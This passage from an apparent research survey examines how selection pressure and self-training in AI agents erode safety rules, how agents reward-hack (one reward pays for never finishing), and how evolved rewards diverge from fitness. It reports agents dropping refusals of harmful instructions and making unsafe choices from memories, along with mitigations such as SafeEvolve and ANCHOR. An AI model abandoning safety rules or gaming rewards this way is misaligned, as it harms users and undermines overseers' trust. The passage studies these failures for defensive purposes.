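In both kinds of system, an edit made for one task stays in place for later ones, and task results are the main evidence of whether the edit was good. In a population, some members may never have made a given harmful edit, but if that edit also raises the score, selection spreads it. Under the DGM's formula for choosing parents, an agent that completes 47.2 percent of its tasks is 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one that completes 35.7 percent, if both have the same number of children.

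Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyze this pressure in *Alignment by Socialization*, using the growth model that Lo and Zhao applied to faulty evaluators. The model's two actions are now finishing a task and keeping a rule of conduct, and f is the share of an agent's copies that finish the task. If the scorer rewards only finished tasks, only the copies that finish reproduce, with m offspring each. The lineage then grows by a factor of m × f per generation, so the lineage with the highest f outgrows the others. The agents' built-in objectives don't affect this result, because selection acts only on what the agents do.

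Suppose one lineage keeps the rule 5 percent of the time and another never does. The second grows faster by a factor of 1/0.95 per generation. If it starts as 1 percent of the population, it reaches half after about 90 generations. Real searches are usually less strict than this model, since a candidate that fails one task can still reproduce. Selection also acts against the rule only where the rule and the task conflict.

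Brennan and colleagues also calculate how long good conduct lasts if people have first rewarded it. Their learner keeps a count of which action earned a reward in each situation. After h rewards for keeping the rule and then n rewards for finishing the task, it breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n),

if it had no initial preference. The table shows what happens when such an agent moves to an environment that rewards only finished tasks.

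| Earlier rewards for keeping the rule | Task-only rewards until it breaks the rule half the time | Task-only exposures until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

An agent with 100 times as much good experience takes less than 10 times as long to first break the rule. If 100 copies of the most experienced agent run at once, one of them will probably break the rule within 4 exposures, compared with 37 for a single copy. A learner that gives recent rewards more weight is even less stable. If each reward moves its behavior a tenth of the way toward the rewarded action, it breaks the rule at least half the time after 7 task-only rewards, no matter how long it trained before.

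The formula also applies to populations whose members do not learn. If every lineage has a fixed tendency to break the rule, and these tendencies start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection alone changes the population's average in exactly the same way. A population can therefore lose a rule at this rate even though no individual agent changes.

### A new objective or a bad rule?

An agent that gives unnecessary refunds may have acquired a new objective, such as getting high ratings, or it may just follow a bad rule, such as "offer a refund." If refunds stopped earning high ratings, an agent that pursues ratings would look for something else that earns them, while an agent that follows the rule would keep giving refunds.

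Most of the evidence fits agents following a bad rule better than agents pursuing high ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent's memory linked some action with past success, although the action was wrong for the new request. In one, a medical assistant remembered that reassurance had worked well, and it recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. This is a poor way to get high ratings, but an agent applying a rule copied from earlier cases would do it. Agents built on seven models made unsafe choices in 71.8 percent of these cases on average, and made none when they had no memory. The harmful tendency therefore depended on the stored text, not on a change in the models' weights.

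Telling the agents to treat memories as references and to decide for themselves reduced unsafe choices to 51.4 percent. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent. Some of SEABench's failures have an even simpler explanation, since a tool that reveals private details by default will do so whatever the calling agent's objective.

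The evidence is less clear for agents that retrain their own weights, because nobody can delete a stored lesson and see whether the behavior goes away. In Shao and colleagues' tests, a computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites after training on tasks built around its own failures. The agent seems to have lost a restraint, which does not require a new objective. Shao and colleagues suggest that repeated feedback may also strengthen a model's general focus on reaching goals and pleasing users. That would be closer to a change of objective, but it is only their hypothesis.

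### Changing how updates are accepted

If agents lose good behavior because nobody scores it, developers can test for that behavior before accepting an update. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the safety instructions and skills in an agent's harness. Its program changes one component at a time and runs the old and new harness on the same tasks. It accepts the change only if the average reward rises by a set amount and neither safety nor performance on harmless tasks gets worse. It stores each version so people can undo a change later. The method then trains the model's weights, first on safe, successful examples of using the new harness, and then by reinforcement learning that rewards both safety and useful work.

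With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, the success rate of malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data fell from 2.37 to 0.79 percent, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks rose from 59.79 to 61.86 percent. On a benchmark of openly harmful requests, refusals rose from 28.98 to 83.83 percent. These gains come from the harness and the training together, so the results don't isolate the acceptance test's contribution.

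Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, keep the reward unchanged and add a supervisor to a model that trains on problems it sets itself. The supervisor is a separate language model that reviews those problems, the first model's reasoning and answers, and the results. A summary of the supervisor's comments is added to the prompt for the next training step. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers on three benchmarks, and "fixed prompt" means the same kind of guidance without the supervisor's feedback.

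| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed prompt | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |

ANCHOR gave a lower rate than plain self-training for every model, and average scores in coding and mathematics fell by at most 1.8 points. Two of the coding models still ended up less safe than they had started. The three models not specialized in coding became safer by this measure even when they trained without a supervisor, but they also became much worse at resisting misleading memories of past success. On that test, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 61.0 to 34.1 percent with plain self-training and rose to 73.2 percent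 with ANCHOR. Measuring only one of these properties would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses acceptance tests to protect skills an agent already has. The method lets the agent solve each training task once with access to the answer, then compares failed attempts with that solution to find the first wrong step. One test rejects edits that contain leaked answers or too many worked examples. Another accepts an edit only if it improves results on the current batch of tasks without making them worse on recent batches. HarnessEvolve was more accurate than the competing methods on all five sets of tasks, and beat the best of them by 21.6 percentage points on questions about telecommunications networks. Because its tests measure accuracy, they would not stop an edit that made the agent careless with private data, unless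 someone added tasks that check for this.

Acceptance tests can also miss a slow decline. SafeEvolve compares each new harness with the one just before it. If an agent refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and is tested on 200, chance alone moves the result by about two points, so a loss of one point will often pass unnoticed. Twenty such losses would bring refusals down to 70 percent. Also comparing each new version with the original agent would reveal the decline much earlier.

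## Why can selection favor a reward that differs from fitness?

An agent's objective can differ from the fitness function even when that function has no loopholes or unscored behavior and captures exactly what the designer wants. This can happen when evolution sets an internal reward and the agent learns from it during its life. Selection favors a reward that differs from fitness when learning from it leads to higher fitness than learning from fitness itself, which can happen.

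*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalized this idea as a search problem. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) extended it to agents that can't observe everything they need to know.

### The optimal reward

An agent A learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behavior to collect as much reward as it can. R is the set of reward functions it could have, each of which turns what the agent has observed and done into a number at every step. P is a probability distribution over the environments in which the agent may have to live. The history h is the full record of the agent's observations and actions over its life, and the fitness function F gives that record a score. The optimal reward is

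r* = arg max E[F(h)] over all r in R, where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩.

To evaluate a reward r, one draws an environment M from P, lets the agent learn there with r, and scores the resulting history with F, which the agent itself never uses. E is the average score over many such lives, and r* is the reward with the highest average.

R has to include the fitness-based reward, r_F. If fitness is the number of children, for example, r_F could give 1 point at each birth and 0 otherwise. Let V(r) be the average fitness of agents with reward r. Then V(r*) ≥ V(r_F), because r* has the highest V of any reward in R, including r_F. The inequality holds for any agent, any environments and any fitness function. It concerns only averages, so r* may do worse than r_F in some environments. A real search may also fail to find r*.

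The two are equal if r_F already leads the agent to behave as well as any reward could. Singh and colleagues note that a simple fitness-based reward is enough for the agent to reach the best behavior if the environment stays the same, the agent observes all it needs, its learning method works, and it lives long enough. Even then, the agent may lose much of its lifetime's fitness while it is still learning. A different reward can do strictly better when the agent's life is short, when it can't plan far enough ahead, or when its senses miss something important. The optimal reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the environments.

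### Rewarding an agent for opening boxes

In the boxes experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid that walls divide into four connected rooms. Two of the four corners contain a box, which gives six possible environments. The boxes' positions vary between lives but stay fixed within one. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it in that step. An open box has a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step. The agent is hungry the rest of the time.

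The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where s′ is the new state, b ranges over the actions available there, α is the learning rate, and γ is 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random. Because of γ, a meal 100 steps away counts for only 37 percent as much as a meal now, although fitness counts them equally. Even with a fitness-based reward, the agent does not pursue exactly what F measures.

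Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes but not on its location. In one condition, the agent lived 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half of its life. The table gives the best reward of any kind and the best fitness-based reward for each condition.

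| State | Food always: best | Food always: fitness-based | Food later: best | Food later: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
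| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both of the best rewards favor opening a box, although opening alone adds nothing to fitness. The agent gained 0.1 or 0.2 points for opening a box when food was always present, and lost 0.01 points instead of 0.05 when food came later. Both rewards also give more for a meal when both boxes are open, which encourages the agent to eat at one box and then go to the other. This helps in most environments because the trip usually takes less time than waiting for the first box to close.

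In both conditions, average fitness over 200 sampled environments was higher with the best reward than with the best fitness-based reward. Singh and colleagues show the totals only as curves. In the later-food condition, the fitness curve for the best reward rose at a nearly constant rate once food appeared, because the agent had spent the first half of its life learning to reach and open the boxes. With the fitness-based reward, every state in the first half earned the same −0.01, so the agent had no reason to learn about boxes. After food appeared, it mostly waited near one box, ate when it could, and ignored the other.

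Psychologists call doing something for its own sake intrinsic motivation, and opening empty boxes looks like an example. Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic motivation differs from a taste for food only in degree. Both activities are rewarding because they predict reproductive success, but eating is more directly connected to it.

The experiment also shows that two rewards can express the same goal but lead to different behavior. A fitness-based reward that gives 0 for hunger did far worse than one that gives a small negative number. This is probably because the agent's estimates start near zero, so when each hungry step gives a negative reward, actions it has tried soon look worse than untried ones, and it explores. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues more generally that many reward functions can encode the same preferences, but a particular agent may behave differently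 with each.

### Rewarding an agent for variety

In the second experiment, most of the weight in the best reward was on something other than food. The agent lives on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. The agent notices the worm only when they are on the same square. After the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

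This agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan as far ahead as necessary. The weakness is that the model treats the current observation as all there is to know, so it does not keep track of which corridors the agent has just checked. The reward functions had the form

r = β_F φ_F + β_c(1 − 1/c).

Here φ_F is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. A positive β_c rewards actions the agent hasn't tried recently.

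| Reward | β_F (eating) | β_c (variety) | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random behavior | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, but the next worm is never where the last one was. The best reward weighted variety nearly seven times as heavily as eating. This reward made the agent search the corridors systematically throughout its life, even though its model was just as wrong.

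Engineers often help a learner with shaping rewards, which add points for progress toward the goal and subtract points when the agent loses ground. These rewards do not change which behavior is optimal, and their effect fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that this makes them useless here, because the behavior that looks optimal to the agent under the fitness-based reward is the one that gets it stuck. The agent needed a different goal in order to eat more worms.

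### Hunger and thirst

The 2009 paper also used the Hungry-Thirsty domain, a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 10 percent per step. A successful meal removes hunger for one step, and fitness rises by 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly raise fitness. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The best one is shown below.

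| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 points more per step if it is also thirsty, so drinking improves its reward immediately. With a reward for food alone, the agent's estimate of the value of drinking rises only through later meals, and Q-learning extends the effect of a meal back only about one step per trip. If the food is eight steps from the water, the agent has to make roughly eight trips before a meal raises its estimate for drinking.

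Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range around that value helped. Some rewards made being free of thirst so attractive that the agent drank far more and did not eat often enough. Selection would therefore favor a limited penalty for thirst.

In the lower row of the table, the agent gets a larger reward for a meal if thirst returns at the same moment, which looks odd. Singh and colleagues disregard these cases in their analysis of the thirst penalty because the agent is almost always hungry. These values may serve no purpose, like idle connections in an evolved network.

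The reward and the learning process store different kinds of information. In every environment, an agent has to drink in order to eat, and the reward reflects this. The positions of food and water change from life to life, so each agent has to learn them.

A reward can be very informative about how to reach the goal and still work badly. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, tried rewarding an agent in each state with the fitness it could expect from there if it behaved optimally. In a simple three-room grid, the agent did no better than with random negative rewards. It spent most of its time around one square that was not the goal, probably because it had found a loop of well-rewarded squares and stayed in it.

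### Searching for rewards with genetic programming

Exhaustive search shows which rewards selection would favor, but not whether evolution could find them. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) tested whether it could on the Hungry-Thirsty domain, using genetic programming, which evolves small programs. Each program took the agent's state as input and returned a reward, and was scored by the fitness of agents that learned from that reward in a range of environments.

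When the programs received only hunger and thirst, the same information as in the exhaustive search, the best evolved reward led to higher fitness than the best of the 3,240. Niekum attributes this to evolution's finer range of values, since the exhaustive search tried only a fixed set. Adding the agent's two coordinates made the search space much larger, and progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better. Adding two or four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

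These were early results on a domain that Niekum had chosen for its simplicity, and a search over a coarse grid of values is not hard to beat. But they show that evolution can pick out the useful inputs without an engineer's help. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identifies three kinds of problems where reward search may be especially useful: varied environments, environments that change during an agent's life, and short lives. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, comments there that the gain seems slight in a static environment and larger in changing environments or short lives. This fits the theory, because an agent with a long life in a stable environment has time to learn from a fitness-based reward.

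The usual advice to engineers is to reward an agent for reaching its goal, not for how it gets there. Singh and colleagues consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand, because agents rewarded for a subgoal often learn to collect that reward and never reach the goal. A search can safely ignore the advice more often, because it tests each reward by measuring the fitness of agents that use it.

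### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg gives the example of a chess program rewarded only for winning, which gets very little feedback. Extra points for capturing the opponent's queen may help it learn to win, even though the designer does not care about queens. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a reward that differs from the designer's is useful because agents have limits. They call an agent bounded if limits on its computation or design restrict the behaviors it can produce. An unbounded agent could use any rule that turns its history into actions. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a different reward cannot help an unbounded agent, since it can already maximize the designer's reward. This is almost true by their definition, because no agent can do better than the best possible rule.

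One experiment on bounded agents varied planning depth in the worm environment but let the agent see the worm from anywhere. Reaching the worm never required planning more than eight steps ahead. At each depth from 0 to 9, the experiment searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and for variety. At depth 0 the agent moved at random whatever its reward, and at depth 8 or more the reward for eating alone was already optimal. At depths in between, the mixed reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

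Three further experiments used agents that planned far enough ahead but had limited senses or faulty models. The first repeated the hidden-worm experiment with lives of 200,000 steps. In the second, the agent could not distinguish between two squares in a dark room. In the third, the agent's model did not account for how the direction of a strong wind depended on the worm's location. The last column shows results for a well-informed agent in the first experiment, the best agent that avoids the dark room in the second, and an optimal agent in the third.

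| Limit | Worms per step, designer's reward | Worms per step, best reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm hidden | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark squares look alike | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Wind modeled wrongly | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

With the designer's reward, the hidden-worm agent ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. A longer life does not help an agent that keeps making the same mistake. In the other two environments, the best reward included a large penalty for being in locations where the agent's model made errors, so the agent took a longer route around those locations. The best reward for each of these two environments also worked well in the other.

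These results support the claim that the best reward depends on the agent's particular weakness. However, the researchers chose the reward features with each weakness in mind, so the experiments show that a suitable reward exists, but not that evolution would come up with those features.

### What happens when the agent becomes more capable

The planning-depth experiment suggests that selection stops favoring a reward that differs from fitness once an agent is capable enough for its environment. But an agent that cannot plan at all gets no benefit from a better reward, so the pressure toward a mismatch grows with ability before it shrinks. Planning eight steps ahead is also much more effective on nine squares than it would be in a larger task. Sorg's thesis found that specially chosen rewards improved even UCT, a strong planning method, in tasks that included the board game Othello.

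Selection may not restore the fitness-based reward even where a different one no longer helps, because rewards that lead to the same behavior result in the same fitness. A lineage that inherited a preference for variety from weaker ancestors would reliably lose it only if the preference reduced fitness.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect selection to sometimes favor a reward that differs from fitness. If an agent already behaves optimally with the fitness-based reward, a different reward can't improve its behavior and may make it worse. Singh and colleagues cite a related analysis by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, which found that an agent without a full understanding of the world benefits from valuing intermediate steps, such as eating, as well as its number of descendants. An agent with a full understanding does strictly better if it values only its number of descendants.

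Sorg and colleagues did not test this directly. They searched for a new reward at each planning depth and never gave a strong planner the reward that suited a weak one. The rewards themselves suggest that the harm would vary a great deal:

- In the boxes experiment, a perfect learner would still eat. Once it has opened a box, it gains 0.3 or 0.7 by eating and loses points if it doesn't.
- In the hidden-worm experiment, a worm is worth 0.147 points. Choosing an action last tried 20 steps ago over one last tried 5 steps ago is worth 0.148. An agent that could see the worm and plan a route to it would therefore often have reason to take a detour first.
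- In the dark room, the penalty depends on the agent's own errors. An agent with an accurate model would make few, so the penalty would nearly disappear and leave the agent free to take the shorter route.

Sorg and colleagues' last experiment offers some evidence that one reward can suit agents of different ability. The task was to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line in as few steps as possible. They varied how finely the learner divided the arm's positions and speeds. The best reward they found was about h − 0.1 at every resolution, where h is the height of the tip. It helped at every resolution except the coarsest. But finer resolution also reduced how much the learner could generalize, so it did not simply make the learner stronger.

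A much stronger agent could defeat the purpose of that reward. The reward is positive whenever the tip is above a height of 0.1, but it stops when the tip crosses the line at 0.5 and the attempt ends. Because the learner did not discount future reward, an agent that could keep the tip between those heights would collect more by never finishing. The reward works because the learners were not good enough to do this.

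In another partial test, Dabney and Barto took the Hungry-Thirsty reward that exhaustive search had found for a Q-learner and gave it to an agent with a different learning method. The new agent did well with it, slightly better than with a reward they had found for that agent by following the slope of fitness. But it also did well with a simple reward for not being hungry and a small penalty otherwise, so the reward from the exhaustive search was less necessary for this agent than for the Q-learner.

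A designer can keep a reward from becoming outdated by adjusting it as the agent changes. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, describes a method that does this during the agent's life, using the agent's experience to estimate which change in reward would best serve the designer's goal. A reward that evolution has fixed at birth can't adapt. If an agent starts out ignorant and becomes skilled, the same reward has to guide it at every stage, so the optimal reward is a compromise weighted by how much each stage contributes to fitness.

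## Which rewards evolve when agents also learn during their lives?

Singh and colleagues scored each candidate reward by the fitness of agents that learned from it. Animals inherit tastes and aversions, learn from them, and have more or fewer offspring as a result, without a separate scoring step. Several simulations work the same way, and the rewards that evolve in them agree with fitness best where a wrong reward would leave an agent with far fewer offspring.

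### Survival as the only feedback

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Their simulated world contained plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees that gave shelter. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into movements, and the evaluation network turned it into a number rating how good the situation was. Agents inherited the starting weights of both networks. Learning changed the action network, while the evaluation network stayed fixed for life and supplied the internal reward.

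An agent learned from changes in its own evaluation. If Eₜ is the evaluation at step t, the learning signal is

r = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁.

Learning made an action more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. An agent would therefore learn to approach whatever its evaluation network rated highly when nearby, whether plants or carnivores. Nobody wrote a fitness function; agents died if they ran out of energy or health and reproduced if they had enough energy.

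Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced more populations that lasted to the end of the simulation than either did alone, but they gave no confidence intervals or significance tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt Ackley and Littman's simulated world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. Each trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested controllers made of two if-then rules with adjustable weights.

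| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Trials that lasted all 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Networks, learning only | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Networks, fixed random weights | 905.4 | 133 |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Networks, evolution only | 836.9 | 92 |
| Rules, learning and evolution | 1,277.1 | 902 |
| Rules, learning only | 1,149.1 | 551 |
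| Rules, evolution only | 1,013.0 | 254 |

The rerun confirms the original ranking, but learning accounts for most of the advantage. Adding learning to evolution gained the networks 239 steps, compared with 61 for adding evolution to learning. Agents that learned without inheriting anything also outlived agents with fixed random weights by 109 steps, although selection had never shaped their evaluations. Some of the benefit of learning therefore doesn't depend on a good internal reward. It may come from trying something else after a setback, which keeps an agent from pushing against the same wall until it starves. The limit of 2,000 steps also leaves evolution little time, so these figures are weak evidence of what it could add in a longer run.

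Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities decided which agents died and which reproduced. A network that added them up would already have produced a decent reward. Batali and Grundy therefore built worlds in which the agents' inputs did not mark which states were good. In one, the state of the world was a four-digit binary number, and each of the four actions flipped one digit. Fitness rose by 1 whenever exactly two digits were 1, fell by 1 when three or four were, and otherwise stayed the same.

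In some of these worlds, populations evolved fairly accurate evaluations, and learning agents did better than agents whose behavior was entirely inborn. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often made adaptive behavior more likely. Some distortions made important features of the world easier to learn, and others encoded a useful strategy directly. The theory of optimal rewards predicts such distortions for agents with limited abilities, and here they arose through selection, without an experimenter comparing thousands of rewards.

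When nobody writes a fitness function, it can also be unclear what selection favors. Kevin Kelly describes in *Out of Control* how Ackley edited the genes of some well-adapted creatures so that they used resources that the evolved creatures had left unused. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is an anecdote, but it shows that a reward can help an individual succeed and still make its population less likely to survive.

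### Inborn behavior and the decay of rewards

Learning can also change what evolution makes innate. Suppose an agent finds food only if ten switches in its controller are all set correctly. Without learning, an agent with nine correct switches finds no more food than one with none, so selection cannot favor it. But if genes set five switches correctly and the agent tries random settings for the other five, it needs about 32 tries to find food. An agent with only four switches left to learn needs about 16, so it eats sooner and has more offspring. Selection can then fix the switches one at a time, until agents are born with all ten set correctly.

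This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Nothing an agent learns enters its genes. Learning only gives an advantage to agents born close to the right behavior. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan showed that in a search of this kind, one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a new organism.

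According to *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct*, if learning has no drawbacks, learned behavior stops becoming innate once every individual can reliably learn the best behavior. If learning has drawbacks, such as a young agent going hungry while it practices, selection keeps replacing learned behavior with innate behavior until little or no learning remains.

Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond the original time limit to test its stability. As good behavior became innate, the inherited evaluations that served as the agents' internal reward decayed. This effect is called shielding, because good inborn behavior shields a bad internal reward from selection.

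Suppose the charger robot drives to its charger from birth, and a mutation reverses its internal reward so that it rewards darkness. Learning needs 1,000 steps to overcome the inborn habit, but most robots have reproduced by step 500. The mutation barely reduces their number of offspring, so it can spread by chance. Unlike an idle connection, the reversed reward is active in every robot that has it, and any of these robots that lives long enough will slowly learn to avoid the charger. If a designer took the best robot from this population and ran it for a week, it would get worse at reaching the charger as it learned.

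Ackley and Littman's long run followed a single population, so it shows that shielding can happen but not how common it is. Shielding requires agents to inherit behavior as well as a reward, and the inherited behavior has to be good enough for an agent to reproduce before learning spoils it.

### Evolved rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed the conditions for shielding, because their agents inherit a reward but no behavior. Each newborn starts with a random network and has to learn everything by reinforcement. The agents are discs on a flat, walled field, with sensors in front and a motor on each side. Eating a piece of food adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive and moving both use energy, so an agent has to eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps. The chance of dying rises with age and with low energy, and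 the chance of having a child rises with energy. A child receives 40 percent of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function:

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|.

Here n is the number of pieces of food eaten in that step, and |a| is the strength of the motor output. Evolution sets only the two weights, which start close to zero and can range from −10 to 10. A run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

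In all five runs the weight for food became positive, and in most agents it exceeded 4. Kanagawa and Doya expected a negative weight for movement, since movement uses energy, and in three runs it was slightly negative. In the other two it became strongly positive, so those agents were rewarded for wasting energy. Even with a movement weight of 1, an agent with a motor output of 50 and a food weight of 5 would receive a reward of 0.5 per step from moving and, at the average rate of eating, about 0.005 from food. Nearly all of its reward would come from moving, although only eating lets it survive.

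Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns, which have not yet eaten and would otherwise have no reason to explore. The same reward would make an experienced forager waste energy, so they propose letting rewards change between childhood and adulthood. They did not test this explanation. The two kinds of outcome also show that selection can produce quite different rewards under the same conditions.

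The food supply affected which rewards evolved. The next experiments changed either the size of the field, while keeping the amount of food the same, or where food appeared.

| Environment | Average lifetime (steps) | Evolved food weight | Evolved movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | positive, mostly above 4 | strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger field | 5,718 | positive | as in baseline, but slightly lower |
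| Smaller field | 120,668 | slightly positive, rarely large | no clear tendency |
| Food always near the center | 74,318 | almost no change | almost no change |
| Food patch that moves between corners | 6,794 | positive | mostly negative in all five runs |

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that plentiful food weakens selection because agents survive whatever their reward. That is plausible, but agents on the smaller field also lived 19 times as long, so their rewards may have stayed near zero partly because far fewer generations fit into the same number of steps. The baseline and the moving patch are easier to compare because lifetimes and food consumption were almost the same. An agent that wanders at random can find evenly scattered food but often misses a patch, so what it learns matters more with the moving patch, where the rewards for wasting energy mostly disappeared.

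In two further experiments, the field also contained either poor food, worth 0.2 units of energy, or poisonous food, which took energy away. Agents could tell the types apart and had a separate evolvable weight for each. The weight for normal food evolved reliably, but the weights for the less important foods were unstable. In the poor-food experiment, a fully stocked field held 90 pieces of normal food and 30 of poor food, so the poor food contained only about 6 percent of the energy. An agent with the wrong weight for poor food therefore loses little, and selection corrects the weight slowly. An evolved agent's reward may therefore be a good guide to fitness for the things that mattered most to its ancestors and nearly arbitrary for everything else.

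### Selecting agents by whether they win

Internal rewards can also evolve toward an explicit goal. Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III, where a team wins by capturing the other side's flag more often. As in Sorg's chess example, winning alone gives a learner too little feedback, so each agent's internal reward gave points for events during the game, such as picking up a flag.

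The points were chosen through population-based training, in which many agents learn at the same time while playing with and against one another. The program occasionally replaces an agent that loses too often with a copy of a better one, and slightly changes the copy's internal reward and learning settings. The program selects which agents to copy based on winning, but each agent learns from its own points. The agents reached human-level performance, which Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, count among the major successes of training agents against one another.

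A copied agent keeps its predecessor's trained network as well as its reward. This inheritance of acquired traits, which biologists call Lamarckian, does not normally occur in animals. *Out of Control* reports that when Ackley and Littman compared computer searches with and without Lamarckian inheritance on complicated problems, the Lamarckian search found solutions almost twice as good.

This kind of inheritance makes the final reward harder to interpret. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, every agent learned all its skills from the reward it was born with. In population-based training, an agent may have learned most of its skills under its predecessors' rewards, and its current reward only has to improve an agent that already plays well. A new agent trained from scratch with that reward might not learn to play at all. Shielding is possible here too, since a bad change to the reward does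 no harm until further learning damages the inherited skills.

### Habitats

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) go further and remove the outside goal. Each member of their population pairs a reward function, written as a short computer program, with a policy, the behavior that an agent learned from that reward. The environments include simulated bodies, such as a two-legged runner called Cheetah and a one-legged hopper, and a card table with no rules of play. Training does not use the environments' usual tasks.

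In each generation, the program trains a policy for every new reward and then scores every policy under every reward. A reward and its policy survive if the policy gets the highest score in the population on that reward and does better than random actions. A language model then produces new rewards in two roles. As the planner, it looks at the whole table of scores, chooses up to three parents and describes a new behavior to aim for, and as the mutator, it writes the code.

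The following table shows how the survival rule works, with invented scores for three pairs.

| Policy trained for | Score on speed | Score on jump height | Score on leaping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Jump height | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Leaping distance | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

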